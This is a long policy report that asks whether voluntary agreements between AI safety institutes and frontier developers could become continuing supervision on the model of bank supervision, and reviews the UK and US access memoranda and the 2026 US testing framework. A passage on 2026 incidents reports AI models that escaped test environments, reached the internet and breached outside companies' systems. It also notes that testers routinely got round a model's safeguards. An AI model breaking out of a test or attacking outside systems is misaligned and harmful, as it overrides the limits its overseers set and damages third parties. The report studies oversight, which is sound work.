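# Whether Voluntary Agreements Between AI Safety Institutes and AI Developers Could Become Continuing Supervision

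## Safety institutes, bank supervisors and what continuing supervision means

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, without the powers of a regulator. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced one in November 2023. Both deal mainly with frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose models. The institutes see these companies' models before release only because the companies agree to show them. Bank supervisors, by contrast, follow each large bank all year round, judge how well its managers control its risks, and press the bank until it has corrected the weaknesses they find. Whether the institutes' voluntary access could grow into something similar depends on what supervision consists of and which parts of it a company can provide by agreement.

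### The institutes and their legal position

The British body has been called the AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 2025. The American one is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It started as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following a presidential order to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

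*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives the British government's reasons for founding the institute. Developers did their own safety research, but they had no common standard, and most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, where outsiders could not verify the results. Tests that bear on national security required very sensitive knowledge that only governments held. The government also needed to understand the technology before it could regulate it, as it might one day do. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

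The department also said that the institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would bear no responsibility for release decisions. It would exchange information with companies voluntarily. The American institute's role is similarly limited. NIST gives it the tasks of making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helping industry write voluntary standards. None of these tasks would let it compel access, block a release or fine anyone. The federal framework for testing frontier models that the White House finalised in August 2026 is also voluntary, and was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

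No British regulator clearly holds the powers that the UK institute lacks. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, which UK regulators could block the deployment of an AI system. According to the uncorrected transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the minister named one set of conditions, on automated decision-making, and said that most other regimes assess compliance after release. He said the institute's role was to assess models earlier and help developers reduce the risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, examined the same arrangement in July 2026. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap* (2026) summarised its findings as world-class technical capacity that is disconnected from regulatory action.

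### Testing, auditing, regulating and supervising

People use these four words loosely, and an official who has to say whether supervision exists needs them apart.

When the Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the US institute tested the model's capabilities. It did not need Z.ai's consent because the company had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Such a test examines a product, and even an excellent one can reveal almost nothing about how the company makes decisions.

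An auditor checks whether something conforms to a standard that somebody else wrote, and reports the result. For example, an accountancy firm checks a bank's annual accounts against accounting standards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early paper on how governments might oversee developers, raises the possibility of compulsory audits against established frameworks for safety and risk management. An auditor will normally miss a danger that the standard leaves out.

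When a public authority regulates by rule, it sets out in advance what firms must do and penalises those that do not comply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Much still depends on what officials do after the law has passed, which is why *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) concentrates on California's choices in implementing it.

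Supervisors oversee the firm itself. Sam Woods, then head of the UK's bank supervisor, said in a lecture that they monitor firms in a "much more comprehensive and continuous manner" than factory or restaurant inspectors do. In *Clinical supervision*, Woods (2026) compared the supervisor to several other roles. An inspector makes spot checks against rules. A fire warden keeps watch between the checks, because a firm may break a rule the day after the visit or the rule may be out of date. A "meta-regulator", knowing that no outsider can watch everything, makes sure that the firm's own managers and systems catch problems. Woods settled on the doctor, who forms a hypothesis from symptoms, tests it, and revises the diagnosis. According to the Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision*, supervisors are needed because no set of rules can anticipate every risk.

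Supervisors need rules even when they can exercise judgement. Woods rejected the idea that well-empowered supervisors might need no rulebook, because banks would not know what the authorities expected of them, two supervisors might treat like cases differently, and a legislature would struggle to hold supervisors to account. These concerns are stronger for AI, which has few settled standards. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) nevertheless recommends starting frontier AI regulation largely from high-level principles, with close oversight of how developers apply them, and raises the possibility of placing regulators permanently in developers' offices.

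Applying the banking model to AI developers faces a serious objection. Woods traced the intrusiveness of bank supervision to a peculiarity of banks: a deposit is a debt of the bank, so the product is only as sound as the company, and the public interest lies in the health of the company as a whole. An AI model is much easier to separate from its developer. If tests of the model caught everything that mattered, supervising the developer as well would be an unnecessary expense.

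Events in the summer of 2026 count against that view. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had exploited a flaw in a cybersecurity test's infrastructure, reached the internet and breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In August Meta reported that a misconfigured test had let one of its models attack an outside service, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Anthropic said that some Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during tests, Sandle reported for Reuters. The harm in these cases came from how developers and their contractors ran tests, which a pre-release evaluation of a finished model does not examine.

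### An ordinary year at a large bank

According to the Federal Reserve's *Approaches to Bank Supervision*, in figures last updated in April 2023, each of the eight largest and most interconnected American banks had a team of 15 to 20 examiners who worked only on that bank. In a typical year, the bank went through about 27 examinations of its own and about 20 "horizontal" ones, in which examiners study one subject at several banks at once. Between examinations, the team met managers frequently, at times daily, after reading the bank's internal reports and audits. The team could change its plan for the rest of the year based on what it learned. The bank received a confidential rating at least once a year.

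British supervision relies more on conversation and letters. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2023), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, says directors should expect regular dialogue with supervisors, individually or as a board. Banks send in data, and supervisors periodically check its quality. For an on-site review they might pick a single trading desk, talk to its staff, read internal documents and run tests. They can also commission a report from a "skilled person", usually a professional services company, without implying that the bank has done anything wrong.

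All this informs a Periodic Summary Meeting, which the bank does not attend. Senior officials decide there what concerns them most about the bank, and colleagues outside the day-to-day work challenge their reasoning. Most banks then receive an individual letter. The authority expects the bank to put a named senior manager in charge of each key risk and action, tells the board when and how it will check that the problems have been fixed, and may ask how success or failure will affect that manager's pay. For example, if a board has never decided how long a system outage the bank could tolerate, the authority may expect it to set a limit, improve the information directors receive and rewrite the bank's continuity plans. The authority considers banks' arguments but warns that "firms should not approach their relationship with us as a negotiation."

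American examiners write their findings as "matters requiring attention", with a more urgent grade for deficiencies the bank must prioritize correcting. Each finding goes to management and the board, and describes the deficiency and what the bank would look like once it is fixed. At the end of 2025, the eight largest banks had 121 open findings, an average of about 15 each, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*. If a deficiency is serious enough, the supervisor can lower the bank's rating or begin an enforcement action.

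Britain and the United States are both scaling back this kind of bank supervision. From March 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority began to move larger firms from a yearly to a two-year cycle of summary meetings, while keeping up regular contact. In May the Federal Reserve revised its statement of supervision's purpose, which is now to identify serious threats early and to encourage or direct banks to deal with them promptly. The law firm Orrick (2026) noted that the revision steers examiners towards material financial risks and away from processes and paperwork that pose none. An AI safety institute that adopted the new American emphasis unchanged could easily dismiss a developer's weak procedures as paperwork, although weak procedures were part of what went wrong in the summer's test incidents.

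Staffing also differs greatly. The Federal Reserve had about 550 examiners for those eight banks. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year to cover all developers and all its research.

### The eight-point test

Continuing supervision is standing oversight of a whole firm by a public body that forms judgements, raises findings and follows them up, both at product releases and between them. The eight points below break that definition into conditions that an official can check separately. For each condition, it helps to ask whether goodwill would be enough or whether a contract could secure it. Goodwill here means that the firm cooperates because it wishes to at the time, while a contract means that it has promised in advance and would face consequences for breaking the promise. The access agreements that developers have signed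 so far, mostly memoranda of understanding, may not be contracts in this sense.

1. Assured entry. The supervisor can start and continue its work even when the firm would rather it did not. American regulators must carry out a full on-site examination of each bank every 12 months, or 18 in some cases, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators* explains, so a bank in trouble cannot put off the visit. A contract with a fixed term and a long notice period could give an institute the same assurance until the term ran out. Goodwill is weakest here, because it may fail just when the firm has something to hide or a quarrel with the government. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports of that prospect in Britain.

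2. Scope covering the whole firm. This takes in the board, pay and incentives, security, the models that staff use internally, and whether employees dare to raise concerns. The Dutch central bank goes as far as studying how bank boards behave. Nothing prevents a developer from agreeing to a scope this wide, by contract or informally, though it would be opening up matters far more sensitive than a model's test scores.

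3. Continuity between releases. A developer settles its safety budget, its deadlines and the design of its test environments long before there is a product to evaluate. Regular meetings are cheap, and goodwill can sustain them for years. A written calendar would help when a launch is close and everyone at the company is busy.

4. Access to documents and people. Documents show what a firm has decided on paper, and interviews can show whether anybody acts on it. A contract can name classes of document and grant private interviews with staff. Goodwill usually leaves the selection to the firm, and an outsider cannot ask for a memo whose existence nobody has mentioned. British bank supervisors have statutory powers to demand information for this reason among others.

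5. A judgement by the supervisor. Someone in the public body has to conclude that the firm's controls are adequate or that they are not, and put their name to it. Test results alone leave that conclusion to the reader. Here the obstacle lies mostly with government, since the UK institute's founders chose not to have it certify systems as safe. Ministers could ask it to assess firms without any developer's permission, although it would need the access in points 1 to 4 to do the job well.

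6. Follow-up of findings. A finding without an owner, a date and a later check is advice. Goodwill can carry this a long way. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, founded in the 1860s, had only limited formal powers at first, and by Woods's account it still examined banks regularly, identified problems and expected banks to fix them, often relying on influence. A contract could add a duty to answer each finding in writing by a set date.

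7. A consequence if the firm refuses. British supervisors can restrict a bank's business, require changes to its board or impose a fine. A contract could provide something milder, such as a right for the institute to publish the refusal, or to withdraw help that the developer values. It cannot provide a sanction in the strict sense, a penalty that falls on a firm without its consent. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked for a statutory power to delay launches, arguing that Anthropic had released a model although the UK institute had found ways round its safeguards, an exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

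8. Independence from the firm and from day-to-day politics. Woods thought the risk of capture, in which a supervisor comes to see things as the firm does, unusually high in banking because the contact is so close. Voluntary access adds a cruder pressure: an institute that offends a developer may lose its next model. A contract could forbid the developer to end access in response to a finding. No developer can protect an institute from its own ministers, however. When the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US institute in 2025 and gave it a new mission, the US Department of Commerce quoted Lutnick's complaint about "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. Protection on that side has to come from the state, through rules on appointments, budgets and publication, and a statute is the usual place for them.

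## What the access agreements promise

Five developers have agreed to let the US institute test their models: OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, then Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The British government published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind during 2025, and Microsoft announced an agreement with the UK institute in May 2026. Almost every promise on the public record is about models rather than how the companies run themselves. However, several of the documents remain unpublished and may contain other promises.

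### How to read an access agreement

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do. It usually has no legal force, but the title alone does not determine this. Any explicit statement of whether the memorandum is binding tends to come near the end.

The kind of document matters just as much. If the full text of an agreement has no clause on staff interviews, for example, the parties made no promise about them in that document. A press release contains only what somebody chose to announce. It is decent evidence that a promise exists, loosely paraphrased, but if it doesn't mention a promise, the agreement may still contain it. The same is true of a company's blog post, whose writers have more reason to flatter the company.

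A strong agreement might say that the developer will give the institute every model it plans to release, with safeguards removed, at least 30 days before anyone outside the company can use it, and will answer each finding in writing within 14 days. An official could check on any given day whether the developer had kept that promise. Small changes in wording would weaken it. If "will" became "may", the developer would have promised nothing. If "every model" became "major models", the developer could decide which ones were major. Without the 30 days, it could hand over a model the day before launch, and without the duty to answer, it could ignore the institute's findings.

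The closing terms should state how long the agreement runs, how much notice a party must give before leaving, and who may see the results. The rest of the document matters too. If a ministry signs one agreement covering both safety tests and software it wants to use, a dispute over the tests also puts its access to the software at risk.

### The British memoranda

The most detailed published text is the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses the UK institute, published it on 11 December 2025. The Secretary of State, Liz Kendall, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed it.

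The promise of access takes up half a sentence. Google DeepMind will do joint research with the institute on safety, security and the resilience of society, and will give it "priority technical access to its frontier models". "Priority" implies that the institute comes ahead of somebody, but the parties did not specify whom. They also used the word in the section on science, where British researchers receive "priority access" to tools such as AlphaGenome, and there it seems to mean early or preferential use of a product. "Technical access" could be anything from an ordinary account to a version of the model without safeguards. "Frontier models" is also undefined, which leaves Google DeepMind to decide whether the term covers a model that only its own staff use. The parties did not mention release dates, so the institute could receive a model a month before its launch or a day after.

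The clause on information is more useful to a would-be supervisor. Google DeepMind agreed to an "enhanced technical information exchange" on what frontier models can do and how they affect the world, including "indicators of accelerating AI progress" and emerging security risks. Some of the best indicators of accelerating progress are internal to the company, such as how much of its research AI systems now carry out. The institute could reasonably cite this clause when asking how Google DeepMind uses its models internally, but the company could satisfy the clause by replying with a chart of benchmark scores.

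The memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, so until about December 2028. It is "voluntary, not legally binding" and has no clause on notice or exit, so the term does not protect the institute from the company leaving early. The term does give both sides a date by which to renegotiate. The memorandum also leaves the parties' "existing or future binding agreements" unaffected, so they could sign a binding access contract without changing the memorandum.

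Security is the last of the three subjects. Under the first, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments, and Google DeepMind will seek to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. It may also lend engineers to government projects. The parties agreed that taking part would neither help nor harm Google in competitions for public contracts. That clause protects Google's rivals but does little to protect the institute, whose staff test a company's models while colleagues in the same ministry plan how to use them.

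The two earlier memoranda contain much weaker promises. The only security commitment in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed on 13 February 2025, is that the two sides "will continue their research collaboration" through Anthropic's partnership with the institute and will work together to reduce the risks. The rest is about better online public services, scientific research, supply chains and data on how people use AI in the economy. Ministers credited the deal to the new Sovereign AI unit in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release that also announced the institute's new name, and said they wanted more such agreements to support economic growth. DSIT, which houses the institute that tests Anthropic's models, later became the company's customer too, choosing it to help build an assistant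 for GOV.UK, the government's website. Anthropic describes this work as building on the memorandum.

OpenAI promised even less. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published that July, begins its security section by stating that the parties "will collaborate" to understand and reduce risks. It introduces every specific activity with "may include": a programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research, and work on safeguards. Neither the Anthropic nor the OpenAI text has an access clause or a fixed term, and both are expressly non-binding.

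OpenAI and Anthropic did give the UK institute some access. Both memoranda refer to an existing partnership with the institute, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* calls the company's agreements with the British and American bodies voluntary. Google DeepMind had also worked with the institute for two years, including on model testing, by the time of the December memorandum, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. That announcement introduced another document, a research memorandum that provides for shared data, joint publications and studies of how to monitor a model's written reasoning. The institute described the memorandum's contents but did not publish the text.

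The terms that govern day-to-day testing in Britain are therefore probably in unpublished papers that supplement the memoranda, which ministers published largely to promote investment and adoption. An official taking over this work should ask for those papers first. They may well settle practical matters such as confidentiality and how models are handled, and some may be binding.

### The American agreements

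Neither the American institute nor any of the five developers appears to have published an agreement, so what follows comes from announcements and news reports.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, a press release of 29 August 2024, is the main source on the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company's memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. NIST did not say how long before release the institute would receive the models, who would decide which ones were major, or whether a company had to respond to a suggestion.

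NIST did not address the legal status of the agreements either. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, called them non-binding, which is probably right, since memoranda of understanding normally are. Officials and companies both favour the word "voluntary", but it does not settle whether the agreements are binding, because companies also enter binding contracts voluntarily.

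Those agreements no longer apply in their original form. On 5 May 2026, when the institute announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it said the earlier partnerships "have been renegotiated" to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* cites a spokesperson as saying that the work with OpenAI and Anthropic was continuing under "updated MOUs". Neither statement specifies which clauses changed. NIST's 2024 announcement discussed safety risks and how to mitigate them, while its 2026 announcement discussed national security, "voluntary product improvements" and the state of international competition in AI, and did not mention the UK institute. The difference could reflect new terms or only the new administration's vocabulary.

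The American and British institutes have continued to cooperate in practice. NIST (2025) reported in September that they had together found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that both companies had published accounts of the resulting improvements. The two governments also agreed to exchange staff between the institutes as part of a technology deal, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom. It is unknown whether a developer's agreement with one institute allows that institute to pass confidential findings to the other.

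NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, reports that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because a model's trained refusals of dangerous requests can keep testers from seeing what it could do if someone got round them. But "frequently" describes a practice, so a developer that sent only the fully protected version next time might not break any promise.

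The new agreements also support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through TRAINS, a task force of national security specialists that the institute convenes. Classified work lets testers use secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, but outsiders will see fewer of the results. It also allows a developer's information to spread well beyond the institute. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the institute's staff now also report informally to a White House office.

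NIST praised the agreements for their "flexibility" in responding to new developments. Testers need room to change their methods as models improve, but flexible terms also make it hard to show that a company has fallen short. A supervisor would want the agreements to fix the company's duties and leave the testing methods open.

Microsoft signed with both countries in the same month. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes collaborative work to test the company's frontier models, assess their safeguards and help reduce risks to national security and public safety. Microsoft calls "ongoing, rigorous testing" essential to trust in advanced systems, which is a welcome principle but does not commit it to any particular test.

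### The testing framework of 2026

A month after the May agreements, the American government began to set up a separate way to get access to models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the models with the strongest cyber capabilities.

A developer can start the process by asking the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, decides with the help of a classified benchmark. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen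 their defences.

Thirty days is a maximum, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware. A developer could hand a model over for a weekend and still comply with the order. The timing is otherwise good for a supervisor, because officials can see a model while the company is still working on it and before even selected customers have it. The order's scope is much narrower than that of the institute's agreements, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. The order also does not name the institute, and it lists the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, only among those the lead agencies must consult.

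Under the order, the relevant section does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing models, but lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. The question is fair because a developer that needs the government's agreement on which customers may have a model early is poorly placed to refuse other requests.

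The text of the framework might answer it, but the administration has kept the text secret. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was final but did not explain how the government would measure or report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). After officials met technology companies the next day, it emerged that the plan was to exempt lower-cost "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

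*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court on 1 September to obtain the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. The group's own account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release their products, with no legal authority. But the order rules out compulsory approval, and outsiders cannot tell whether practice matches the order without seeing the framework.

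The lawsuit has produced little information. In mid-September the government released 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of this release. On 30 October the government declined to hand over the main documents, despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

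The index of withheld records that came with the refusal is the best evidence so far of what exists. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of it in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it on grounds that included national security and the confidentiality of official deliberations. Another 28 records, nearly all emails, told AI developers which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release. The earliest dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, and the latest from 17 September, so officials were apparently clearing partners before they had finished the rules. The government cited a draft executive order from May as the legal basis, but withheld that too. In early November 2026 the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court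 ruling on the refusal.

In late September, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported a separate industry accord, which did not make the framework's text public.

### The agreements against the eight-point test

None of the three British texts has a clause on boards, pay or incentives. The best-known promises about how developers govern themselves come mainly from the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. The British texts also give the institute no right to interview staff or request internal documents. An American agreement could contain any of these terms, but nothing in the announcements suggests that one does, and companies and ministers would have had reason to publicize such a concession.

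The agreements are less clear about internal use of models. The US institute has tested unreleased models, and the 2026 framework covers models under development. But officials can test such a model without learning what the company's own staff already do with it, what it can reach on the company's network, and who approved that. No published wording gives officials a right to this information, although Google DeepMind's promise to exchange information gives them a basis for requesting it.

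Companies have fixed problems after tests, but they have no known duty to fix them or even to reply. Under the British texts, a developer can also stop cooperating without notice or explanation. Any notice periods in the American agreements are unpublished.

In the table, "no clause" means that the full text is available and lacks the term, although an unpublished side agreement may contain it. "Unknown" means that the governing text is not public.

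| Condition | UK and Google DeepMind (full text) | UK with Anthropic and with OpenAI (full texts) | US institute and five developers (announcements only) | US testing framework (order public, framework secret) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assured entry | "Priority technical access" for 36 months, not binding; no clause on notice or exit | No clause on access, term, notice or exit; not binding | Access before and after release; legal force, notice and exit unknown | Up to 30 days' access if the developer volunteers; exit terms unknown |
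| 2. Whole firm | No clause on boards, incentives or internal use of models | No clause on boards, incentives or internal use of models | Models only, as far as announced; the rest unknown | Cyber capabilities of models; the rest unknown |
| 3. Continuity | Information exchange and joint research; no calendar | Anthropic: research "will continue". OpenAI: information sharing "may" follow. No calendar | Tests after release and joint research; calendar unknown | Starts during development; contact after release unknown |
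| 4. Documents and people | Technical information; no clause on internal documents or staff interviews | No clause on internal documents or staff interviews | Models, often with fewer safeguards; documents and interviews unknown | Models; documents and interviews unknown |
| 5. Judgement | No clause | No clause | Evaluations of models; any judgement of a firm unknown | Decision on whether a model is "covered"; any judgement of a firm unknown |
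| 6. Follow-up | No clause | Joint work to reduce risks; no duty to answer findings | Feedback from the institute planned in 2024; duty to answer unknown | Unknown |
| 7. Consequence of refusal | No clause | No clause | Unknown | No mandatory licence under the order; other consequences unknown |
| 8. Independence | Neutrality in public contracts; no clause against ending access after a critical finding | No clause against ending access after a critical finding | Unknown | Security agencies and White House officials design the process; safeguards unknown |

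## How dependable the access has been

A developer can give an institute much more access than it promised, or less than everyone assumed, so an official judging the arrangement has to look at what happened each time a new model came out. Five measures cover most of what matters.

### Five measures of access

1. Coverage. Which developers give access, and to which of their models? An institute that sees every model from three companies and none from a fourth knows least about the fourth. A claim to have tested all "major" or "core" models means little without a list of names.

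2. Time before release. The count should start when the testers have a working version and stop when anybody outside the company can use the model, including selected customers and people trying a preview. The days that matter most are those in which the company could still change its safeguards.

3. Depth. At the shallowest level, testers send the model queries and read the answers, as any customer could. At a deeper level, they can test it with safeguards removed. Reasoning traces, the working text that a model writes before it answers, may show that it suspected a test or considered something it did not do. Internal documents, such as the developer's own test results, show whether a finding is news to the company.

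4. Models used only inside the company. Staff may work with a model for months before its release, and some models never reach the public at all.

5. Public checking. Can an outsider establish which models the institute tested, when, and what it found? If not, Parliament has to take ministers' word on the other four.

Access that looks good on one measure can be poor on another. An institute might receive a model without any safeguards, which allows about the deepest behavioural testing possible, but have only four days to use it.

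### The promises of 2023

The British arrangement began with a conversation in May 2023, in which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let officials test their latest models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). When Sunak announced the deal in June as "early or priority access", officials in Downing Street were still trying to work out what that meant. They might receive the models' weights, copies to run on secure government computers, or only a connection to the companies' own servers, where the companies could watch the tests.

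The government got the connection. It also asked for the weights, but the companies regarded these as their most valuable property and feared that other governments would demand them too. Officials dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. The companies did agree not to keep logs of the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers kept classified information out of their queries. For example, they asked about a harmless virus, reasoning that a model able to give expert advice on it could do the same for a dangerous one.

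Access before release came slowly. By January 2025, some 20 months after the meeting, UK AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute sometimes chose to test models that were already public, so the other 13 do not amount to 13 broken promises. It described one such exercise, from April 2024, in its fourth progress report, where it also reported having tested "a frontier model before it was deployed". The public learned of the Gemini Ultra test only from TIME's article, which relied on three unnamed people.

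That the institute has not complained publicly about late access is weak evidence that access arrived on time, because it has good reason not to criticize the developers it depends on. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the developers, and that such dependence was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system.

### The joint evaluations of late 2024

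In their first joint evaluation, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. They examined the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, but they collaborated on methods and on interpreting the results. Staff first tried the tests on a small set of tasks to find and correct faults that might be holding the model back, then ran the full set. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

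The results were mixed, which a single score would not have shown. In the American biology tests, which used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, the model without tools did significantly worse than human experts in every category but one. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute withheld its own biology findings. The testers could routinely get round the model's safeguards.

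The second joint evaluation, of OpenAI's o1, covered three areas and left out safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). OpenAI had supplied an early version without all the protections planned for the public one. This version also had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, so staff had to adapt their own software to it and run the full set of tests twice. On 40 public hacking challenges, the American testers found that o1 solved 45% at least once in ten attempts, against 35% for the best comparison model. On the easier tasks in a different collection, the British testers found that o1 solved 79% and the best comparison model 90%. These figures don't show how much the early version's faults lowered its scores. The institutes warned that a version better adapted to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

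Both reports mention only "a limited period of access" for the testers and give no dates. The US institute's agreements with the two companies date from 29 August 2024. If it received the models only after that, it had at most 54 days with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 98 with o1, which came out on 5 December. The real periods were probably much shorter. The institutes wrote that with more time and resources they could have drawn firmer conclusions, and that users would likely find ways to get more out of both models than the testers had.

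The two evaluations do best on public checking, because anyone can read the methods, the scores, the margins of error and the limitations the testers saw in their own work. However, both institutes expressly ruled out interpreting the results to mean that the models were safe.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and on whether outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing. Two weeks after the release, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported that Google appeared to have broken that promise by not publishing the model card. Google did not say at the time whether either institute had seen the model.

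The company published a short model card 22 days after the release. A longer document on 28 April mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) reports the company's statement that its models went through rigorous checks "including by U.K. AISI" as part of development, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. The company also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after 25 March, though most readers would take the statement in Nolan to mean that the institute had tested the model before its release.

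Both statements can be true if the March launch did not count as the release. Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, had argued in April that the launch was "experimental". She said the company had already run its own safety tests and would publish a model card when the finished product came out. This position is hard to defend because Google had by then opened the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. The parliamentarians asked the company to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety results on a fixed timetable, and to name each outside tester and give the dates of its tests.

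Google's handover of the model is easier to defend than its disclosure of outside testing. Both news reports describe the Seoul promise as a commitment to be open about any outside testing, so a company could give the institute a model late, or never, without breaking it. The 2023 promise was vaguer, but it did cover early access. The government did not press Google very hard in public on either point. When asked in July 2025 to assess Google's compliance, it replied that it expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the institute was talking to every major developer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

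### The position in 2026

In January 2026 a parliamentary questioner asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let the UK institute test their next major models before release, assuming that Google DeepMind had done so with Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to give "a running commentary" on which models the institute tests or can use, citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These concerns have some merit while a model is still secret, because news of a test would alert competitors to a coming launch, but they are a much weaker reason for withholding the names and dates once the models are on sale.

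The American government disclosed more about the number of evaluations. In May, NIST reported a total of more than 40, but that figure doesn't show how many took place before release, how long each one lasted, or how many models a given developer held back.

By July the British minister, Narayan, was willing to name developers. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that the UK was the only country besides the United States able to evaluate closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Charlie Maynard, a member of the committee, asked whether that meant all the models or some. Narayan did not know about the first generation, but said that among recent ones the institute had evaluated "all the core frontier models" from the three companies. The answer did not cover xAI, Meta or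 Microsoft, although Microsoft had announced its agreement with the institute two months earlier.

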